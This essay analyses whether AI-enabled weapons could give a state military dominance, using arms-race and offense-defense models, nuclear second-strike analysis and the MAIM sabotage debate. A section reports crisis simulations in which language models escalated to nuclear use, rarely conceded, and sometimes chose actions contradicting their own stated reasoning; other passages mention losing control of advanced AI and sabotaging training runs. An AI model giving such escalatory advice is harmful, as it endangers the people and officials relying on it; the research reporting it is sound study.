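Hegseth justifies American drones by pointing to the number that adversaries make, and Colonel Liu justifies Chinese drones by pointing to American plans. Both could be sincere, because a government can see a rival's weapons more easily than its intentions. Their countries are in a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

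It is hard to tell whether an AI weapon is meant for attack or defense. The ground robot that guarded a Ukrainian crossroads could have attacked a Russian trench with the same gun. Software that finds flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), work on defensive AI can therefore shift the balance between attack and defense in unpredictable ways.

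This offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing one, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the phrase to mean the extent of the damage or an attacker's power to coerce. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. However, in a model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defense is much easier. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they then need large forces to deter attack and the wars that still happen are large. When attackers have a very big advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly.

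### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, expressed the action and reaction of an arms race in two equations. If *x* and *y* are the amounts of weaponry that two similar states hold, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g* and d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*.

Each side adds weapons in proportion to what its rival has (*k*, the reaction), cuts back in proportion to what it already has because of the burden (*a*), and adds a fixed amount because of a lasting grievance (*g*). If *k* is smaller than *a*, both sides settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*). Otherwise they keep arming forever. In the table, both sides start from zero, with *a* = 0.2 and *g* = 1.

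| Reaction *k* | Each side after 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 0.19 | 9.5 | 18.1 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 17.2 | 63.9 | None |

When *k* is close to *a*, small changes in *k* have a very large effect, but the effect takes a long time to show. After ten years, a race that will stop at 20 looks much like one that will stop at 100.

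When the two states differ, the race levels off if the product of their reactions is smaller than the product of their burdens. If one state reacts at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, and both still have *a* = 0.2, the race levels off with 50 units on the first side and 30 on the second. One restrained state can therefore prevent an endless race, but it has to accept having fewer weapons than its rival.

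Automation probably raises *k*. A state may need a decade to answer a rival's new warship, but Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones within months. The effect on *a* is harder to judge. Robots need no pensions and no soldiers die when they are lost, so a government can sustain a large force more easily. If *a* fell from 0.2 to 0.12 while *k* stayed at 0.1, each side would settle at 50 units instead of 10. But small drones become obsolete quickly, which makes a large stockpile expensive to maintain. If secrecy keeps a government from counting its rival's weapons, it may also react to a worst-case estimate.

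Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, instead model an attacker who weighs profit against cost. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first increases its effort too, as in an arms race. Past a certain point the attack is no longer worth the cost, so the attacker cuts back and eventually gives up. Ebel and Mitra suggest a parallel with the Soviet Union's collapse under the strain of competing with the United States. A government that tries to win an arms race by outspending its rival is hoping for this outcome. But a state that fears conquest has far more at stake than an attacker weighing profits, and it would probably keep spending for much longer.

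### Trading safety for speed

A race can also make the technology more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

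In the model, each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when *μ* = 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

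In these examples, the danger grows as the teams know more about capabilities. When two teams know nothing, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning too little to justify the extra risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level according to how close the second team is. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety and still win, while one that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and will probably cause a disaster.

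Safety work on a weapon would include testing how a drone's software handles crowds of civilians, or limiting which networks a hacking agent may enter. A government that believes its rival is right behind it will be tempted to skip such work. Hegseth's January strategy is an example, since it ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment.

The finding about knowledge needs more caution, because the ignorant teams in the model have no bias. Real governments often assume the worst when they lack information. During the missile scare of the late 1950s, American officials armed faster because they did not know how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. Their model has a single finish line, which fits a decisive weapon much better than drones that both sides improve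 every few months.

### Whether more spending helps attackers or defenders

Defensive spending can provoke a response too. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who invest amounts *A* and *D* in AI for hacking and for stopping hackers. The attacker's AI makes its attacks stronger, by a factor *h*. It also reduces the effectiveness of the defender's AI, *δ*, for example by learning what the defender's detectors miss. The quality of the defender's information about attacks is *s*. Bono then compares how much one more unit of investment by each side changes the chance of a break-in. The ratio of the attacker's marginal gain to the defender's is

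*R* = *h*′(1 + *δDs*)/(*hδs*) + |*δ*′|*D*/*δ*,

where *h*′ and *δ*′ are the rates at which *h* and *δ* change as the attacker invests more. Above 1, an extra unit does more for the attacker than for the defender. The first term is the attacker's gain from stronger attacks, and the second is its gain from wearing down defenses. Both terms grow with *D*, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose it by spending more.

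Most defenders have many systems to protect. If there are *N* of them and neither side has yet invested in AI, the ratio is

*R*₀ = *αN*^*ρ* / (*δ*₀*s*[1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)]).

Here *α* is the initial power of the attacker's AI, *δ*₀ is the initial effectiveness of the defender's, and *ρ* measures how thinly the defender's attention is spread. The most important term is *γ*, which measures how much a warning on one system helps protect the others. Suppose *α* = 1, *δ*₀*s* = 2 and *ρ* = 1. With one system the ratio is 0.5, which favors the defender. With ten systems it rises to 5 if they share no warnings, but stays at 0.5 if they share fully. Armed forces may find it difficult to share warnings because they keep networks separate and restrict access to secrets for good reasons.

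The two sides in Bono's model weigh their costs, unlike the rivals in Richardson's. Their arms race settles at a stable level, though possibly a very expensive one, as long as returns diminish and the attacker doesn't wear down defenses too quickly. Bono adds that strong defenses push a determined state toward simpler methods rather than making it give up. Nobody has measured *h* or *δ* on a real military network, so the model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting who wins.

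Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. Suppose a program has *N* flaws and both sides search for them at random. If the attacker's search would find *A* flaws and the defender's would find *D*, the attacker can expect to hold *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days, or flaws the defender has missed, provided neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*. In a program with 10 flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days if each side finds 1 flaw, 2.5 if each finds 5, and none if each finds all 10. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

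A ground invasion follows the same pattern in their model. The attacker can strike at any of ten points, needs twice the defender's local strength to break through, and can fit at most one unit of force at each point. The defender has to spread its force along the whole front. When each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit of the attacker's force gets through. With three units each, 1.2 units get through. With five each, none does, because the defender is strong enough at every point to stop the attack.

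Missiles are different, because interceptors cannot fill the sky. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, about 10 of 100 missiles get past 100 interceptors, and about 100 of 1,000 get past 1,000. A billion attack drones would be much less frightening if swarms behaved like armies rather than like missiles. Defending drones could perhaps hover around a target and take on several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that large defensive swarms would eventually have the advantage.

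For software, AI is probably bringing the defender's phase closer. If both sides use similar AI models, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But the theoretical model assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, whereas armed forces are slow to install repairs. New code also keeps adding flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, which include many militaries. A state that wanted to use cyber-weapons for dominance would have its best chance while its rivals were still slow to adopt them.

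### Budgets, Ukraine and the spread of weapons

If the United States and China are reacting to each other as Richardson's equations describe, each country's spending should follow the other's. American behavior loosely fits this pattern. The Pentagon created Replicator to counter China, and its request for uncrewed systems has since jumped, though partly because of bookkeeping changes. China's official military budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which looks more like a plan than a reaction. That budget omits some military spending and has no published line for robots, so outsiders can't estimate China's *k* for these weapons. China's defense university revised its strategy textbook three years before Replicator, so the country's interest in intelligent warfare isn't simply a response to recent American programs.

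Wars fought by other countries may have influenced both countries more than each other's budgets have. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study how wars that are not between great powers might make a great-power war more likely. They consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, draws on wartime experience that no test range could have supplied. It scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

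The lessons spread between countries through shared parts, workers and designs. Kempkey and colleagues report that China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to Russia to build Shahed-type drones. Iran designed the Shahed, Russia tested it in Ukraine, and the results improved weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. On the other side, American engineers modeled the LUCAS drone on the Shahed.

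Armed groups without a state's resources also adopt these weapons. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Investigators later looked into reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the rise in attacks came first, so such training can't explain it. The spread so far has mainly been of human skill rather than AI.

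Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that any of this makes a great-power war more likely, and call the increase "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest." They use case histories and earlier research to judge the direction of each effect, but do not estimate its size. Their best counterexample is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars never led to direct war between the superpowers. They answer that Cold War leaders had hours to think and well-tested ways to talk to each other, and that AI could weaken both.

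The spread of drones also makes military dominance harder to achieve. Once a weapon has worked in a public war, every rival has seen what it does and many have recovered the wreckage. The side in the lead could avoid this by keeping its best weapons out of small wars, but then it would have to rely on machines that had never been in combat for a decisive attack.

### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI is an ordinary security dilemma, not an arms race. As Kempkey and colleagues summarize his case, AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that anyone can count, and military spending on it fell far short of the abnormal growth that marks an arms race. Researchers often count a rivalry as an arms race only if both sides increase military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for three years. China's official figure of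 7.2 percent is just below that threshold.

Rendall and colleagues raise similar doubts about a race to build superintelligence. They see much less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to build it first. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with a vested interest.

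These objections are weaker for drones than for AI in general, because drones are easy to count. Russia and Ukraine each went from small numbers of drones to millions within a few years, largely in response to each other. That is an arms race in any ordinary sense, though it is happening during a war. If Congress approves the American budget request for fiscal 2027, US drone spending will grow abnormally fast by almost any definition. But an arms race requires both countries to build up in response to each other, and evidence that China is responding in kind is still missing. For now, "security dilemma" describes the relationship between the United States and China better than "arms race" does.

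Describing AI competition as a race could affect how states behave. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it is. Scharre also worried that competition would push states to field unsafe AI, whatever anyone called it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a government cuts corners because of what it believes about its rival, whether or not the belief is true.

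### How a race could become a war

Kempkey and colleagues note that statistical studies link arms races between established rivals to a markedly higher chance of war. Some of that link surely exists because states arm when they already expect to fight. But AI weapons could also make a crisis more dangerous for reasons that have little to do with how many each side owns.

One danger is that a government may do better by striking first than by waiting. Suppose it values peace at 100, a war that it starts at 60, and a war that its rival starts at 20. If it waits, the expected value is 100 − 80*q*, where *q* is the chance that the rival is about to attack. Attacking looks better only if *q* is above 50 percent. Now suppose that hidden access to enemy networks makes a first strike far more effective, so that a war the government starts is worth 80 and a war its rival starts is worth 0. Attacking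 then looks better if *q* is above just 20 percent. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to suspect the other. These figures are invented, and nuclear weapons would make starting a war look much worse.

Cyber-weapons add to this danger because they are hidden and may not work for long. A government that has broken into its rival's air defenses may lose that access at the next software update, which gives it a reason to act soon. The rival may enter the crisis without knowing that its systems are compromised. Rendall and colleagues point out that both sides could then go to war expecting to win. Such mistakes are more likely because AI's effect on the balance of power is already hard to measure.

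Warning times could also shrink. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. People had to assess every one. An automated system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking each alarm for an attack would have had about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once.

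Automated systems could also react to each other. On May 6, 2010, trading programs helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Suppose two armies used systems that answered every attack with 1.1 times the force. After 20 replies, which would take 20 minutes at one a minute, the violence would be nearly seven times its original level. If the systems answered with 0.8 times the force, the fighting would die out. Commanders could therefore reduce the danger by programming weaker responses, but each side would have to trust the other to do the same, and no outside body could pause the fighting as the futures market paused trading.

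This danger is greatest today where machines already act faster than people, as in missile defense and computer network defense. But AI might also make crises safer by improving early warning or helping to monitor arms agreements. Governments may still have a reason to hand decisions to machines. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in 2025 suggest that automated systems can make nuclear threats more believable by leaving people less able to call them off.

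### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are more likely to be used in a war as advisers than as weapons, and researchers have begun to test their advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had copies of a model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models they tested, which are now obsolete, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

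*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

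| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through the accident rule, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. In 95 percent of games, both sides at least made nuclear threats or preparations, which falls far short of using the weapons.

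After one side took a nuclear action of any kind, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. In one game Claude described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" in its written reasoning, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the grounds that backing down would encourage rivals.

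GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In four open-ended games against the other models, it was restrained and lost every time. In eight games with a deadline, it won six, and its median peak on the escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a win-loss split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

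The experiment has larger limits too. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat a concession as a defeat. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk. No humans played the same game, so nobody knows how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules. Real leaders have advisers, allies and families, whereas a model has nothing at stake in a game. All three models are also much less capable than the best ones available by December 2026, which might behave differently.

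No armed force is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. Officers might still ask one for options during a crisis, especially now that the Pentagon plans to put Grok on its networks. If they had tested the model only in exercises without a time limit, they could conclude it was cautious and then get much more aggressive advice when a rival issued an ultimatum.

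## Whether the weapons could overcome nuclear forces and preventive attack

Even a robot army that could beat any other army could not safely invade a country that would respond with nuclear missiles. To dominate a nuclear power, a state has to prevent that retaliation or survive it with losses its leaders would accept. Its rivals may also attack the AI projects behind the weapons years before anyone fields them.

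### What a second strike does

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy strikes first. It depends on how many weapons survive, so a small, well-hidden arsenal can deter better than a large one that an enemy could quickly destroy. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider the threat of a second strike a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

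The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that AI will leave the threat of nuclear retaliation intact, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it, but now nobody dares invade. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

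Fearon accepts that better drones and targeting could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival values less. This would be what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "subnuclear dominance", which falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. To gain that advantage, the leading state has to defeat its rival's second strike. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to do this: destroy every weapon before launch, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down what the rival fires.

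### Finding the missiles

Silos are the easiest targets because their locations are known. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent, mainly because of better accuracy. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. An attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to order one. But a country that trusts its warning sensors can launch its silo missiles before the enemy's warheads land.

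Submarines are the hardest targets. Pimpale proposes finding them with a large constellation of satellites. Some would use radar to detect a moving submarine's faint surface wake, and others would use lasers that can detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. AI would make the drones capable enough to do this and the network cheap enough to build.

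Submarines are hard to detect with lasers because seawater weakens the light. If each meter of clear seawater removes 3 percent of a laser's light, a pulse that travels down 200 meters and back keeps about five millionths of its strength. A sighting also soon becomes outdated, because a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometers after one hour and 180,000 after a day. The plan therefore depends on the drones. Winter-Levy points out that most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, and that covering the ocean would take enormous numbers of them, some in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

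The side that owns the submarines can also respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming sensors, or keeping its boats close to home, where it can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Navies that hunt submarines can gain a temporary advantage. During the Cold War, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. This could happen again. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick works through many such moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

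Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines but can hide in tunnels, under bridges and under netting. Pimpale would search for them with the same radar satellites. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine 2,000 kilometers away takes about ten minutes to arrive, long enough for a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour to travel 10 kilometers, so the satellites would have to keep watching until impact. During the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show how technology can decide a war, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but the official American survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any launchers. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but a great power would also hide its launchers much better than Iraq did.

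### The odds of finding every submarine

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. If the ten searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the attacker would probably miss at least one. Winter-Levy says that each submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would probably deny the attacker a meaningful victory. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all ten, the attacker would need a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one.

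The searches may well not be independent, which would change the odds a great deal even if the chance of finding any particular submarine stayed at 90 percent.

| How the searches are related | Chance of finding all ten | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| All ten submarines share a weakness, so one method finds all of them or none | 90% | 10% |
| Each search is independent | 35% | Almost zero |
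| The attacker has enough drones to follow only nine submarines at once | 0% | 0% |

A weakness that all the submarines share, such as a propeller with a distinctive sound, greatly improves the attacker's odds. This is a good reason for a navy to operate more than one type.

A weakness in the attacker's own system has the opposite effect. If AI raised the chance of finding each submarine to 99 percent, the chance of finding all ten would be about 90 percent. A one-in-five chance that the other side has a decoy that fools the AI model behind the whole network would lower that to about 72 percent, and the attacker might not suspect that the decoy exists.

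Fearon thinks this uncertainty is almost impossible to remove. A disarming strike requires thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work together the first time, against an enemy trying to deceive them, and nobody can rehearse it realistically. An AI system might estimate a 99 percent chance of success, but it would have no record of past strikes to base that on. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that said it had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

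### Cyber-attack on nuclear command

An attacker who could block the order to fire would not need to find the submarines first. According to a Modern War Institute article, superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber-defenses and disables an enemy's command systems. Such an attack is probably the most natural way for a lead in AI to threaten nuclear forces, because AI has improved at hacking much faster than at anything that involves hardware.

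Nuclear command systems are among the best protected in the world, and their owners can isolate them further. Isolation has limits, since Stuxnet reached a network with no internet connection and a command system still has to send messages. But those messages can be very simple. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper, which only the sender and receiver hold. In an emergency, crews could load the targets into a missile before launch, so it would need no further contact. Each British missile submarine also carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe where hackers cannot alter it, with instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed.

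The effects of a successful attack on communications would also be temporary. Fearon notes that the attacker would have to use the interruption to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government, and destroying the weapons would still require finding the submarines. Pimpale, who is much more worried than Fearon, also thinks it unlikely that hackers could take over early-warning systems outright. They might still confuse or delay a warning. If missiles arrive in ten minutes, a five-minute delay could keep a government from launching its silo missiles in time, though it would not affect submarines on patrol.

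Governments may respond to this threat in ways that make everyone less safe. A government that expects to lose contact with its nuclear forces could let officers launch on their own authority, or let a machine do it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, even though several governments have promised to keep humans in control. Automated launch strengthens deterrence against a deliberate attack but increases the risk of an accidental war.

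### Shooting down what survives

If the attacker failed to destroy a few nuclear weapons, a good missile defense could stop them after launch. Suppose one submarine survives and fires 90 warheads, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting its target. With one interceptor per warhead, about nine warheads get through. With three per warhead, or 270 in total, each warhead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, and there is a 91 percent chance that none do. If each warhead travels with ten convincing decoys, the defense needs almost 3,000 interceptors. These figures assume that the interceptors don't share a flaw.

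Pimpale favors putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles soon after launch. The United States is pursuing the idea in its Golden Dome program. But most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that countering a rapid salvo of ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors.

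The case for missile defense depends on price. In Pimpale's illustration, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favors the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have a large cost advantage. But that would take a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one for the mid-2030s. Interceptors would then cost $1 million each, so a defender that needed three per missile would still spend three times as much as the attacker.

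Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale looks at the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies that spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. The rest of the reduction would have to come from parts, materials and assembly. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because the price of a part includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may be worth only a few thousand.

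A rival can also build weapons that bypass missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Fearon adds hypersonic missiles that maneuver, as well as small bombs that agents could smuggle into the enemy's cities before a war, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A state that had hidden bombs in its rival's cities would be terrifying, but it would also be very hard to disarm.

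### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents. Besides sabotage by tiny drones, he expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He may be right that enough cheap hardware would overcome many of the difficulties above, but his claim depends on the leader building all of it before its rivals can respond.

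Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to advance in many steps and doubt that any state will get far enough ahead to disarm a rival. They illustrate this in *Against racing to AGI* with numbered levels of AI capability. A state at level 30 might be able to disarm a rival at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. Large gaps may be rare because advancing the frontier gets harder while catching up stays fairly easy. Even without stealing the leading model, a competitor can train its own on that model's answers.

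An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, might put one state far ahead of its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this speed also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no state would hold the advantage. They rightly describe none of these arguments as conclusive. If their point about control holds, a government is less likely to become dominant, but an AI it had lost control of could still endanger that government's rivals.

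Much of the remaining disagreement is about inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Fearon compares the discussion to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because for any defense he proposes, somebody can imagine an AI that defeats it, even by mind control. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their objection is fair and is a reason to keep some probability for a complete surprise, but a new invention would still have to work almost perfectly on its first real use.

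The known methods all need large amounts of visible hardware. Rivals would see satellites and interceptors going into orbit for years, so an AI lead of months would leave them time to respond, according to the earlier lead-time calculation. They could build more submarines and decoys, or hide their weapons in new places. The attacker would also face more than one rival. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a nuclear order with three main powers now that China has expanded its arsenal. If the United States struck China, Russia would see the missiles launch and still have its full arsenal.

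On present evidence, a lead in AI is unlikely to eliminate the second strike of a great power that takes care of its nuclear forces. This conclusion is much less secure for a country with few or no submarines, and an industrial explosion would weaken it for every country. Even a failed attempt to overcome nuclear forces would do harm, because governments that fear for their deterrent will probably build more weapons and keep them ready to fire at shorter notice. Pimpale expects them to do so before anyone finishes the systems they fear.

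### Sabotage before the weapons exist

A state that doubts its deterrent will survive could instead attack the AI project that threatens it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project. They named the standoff after mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other with nuclear weapons.

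They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the messages of an AI company's staff |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training runs, stealing model weights, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyber-attack | Deleting code, disabling a data center or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centers or power plants |
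| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Covert sabotage is attractive because training a model is unpredictable even without interference, so developers may blame bad luck if the model turns out worse than expected. Spying is the easiest step. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single zero-day vulnerability in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

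The clearest threshold they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold, the project would achieve a decade of AI development in a year. Rivals would have reason to stop it because the state running it might use the resulting AI to dominate them or might lose control of it.

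Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM "already describes" the AI superpowers' situation, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. AI companies keep enormous numbers of chips in a few huge buildings, and no current defense can protect those buildings from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also attack during construction. A single worried rival can disable a project, so no state can count on finishing one.

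Proposals to keep the standoff stable include putting data centers far from cities, allowing inspections, and agreeing not to fortify AI projects. The last follows the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both would stay vulnerable.

The strongest point in favor of MAIM is that the effects of sabotage don't have to last. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month delay erases the lead. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly, which did little to stop it because Iran could wait, but a similar delay could matter a great deal in a close race. The sabotage does have to come early, because once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable model, copies can run elsewhere and destroying the data center that trained it may achieve little.

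### The case against MAIM

Critics doubt that the threat of preventive attack would work as nuclear deterrence does. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list conditions that make nuclear retaliation credible and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could keep advancing without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Rivals may also be unable to tell how dangerous a project is, especially if the developer hides its data centers or spreads training over many sites. Cyber-attacks might fail, and the developer could rebuild whatever missiles destroyed.

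Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous for China. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expect this, they might treat China's threats as a bluff.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worry that a government with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. They also question whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its AI program, which is the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue.

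Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to a state, attempting it costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage only destroys the project, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 percent. If sabotage also brings a further loss of 100, the attempt stops being worthwhile at 45 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the quiet steps at the bottom of the escalation ladder are poor deterrents by themselves. Deterrence requires threatening something worse than the loss of the project, and the steps that do so could start a war.

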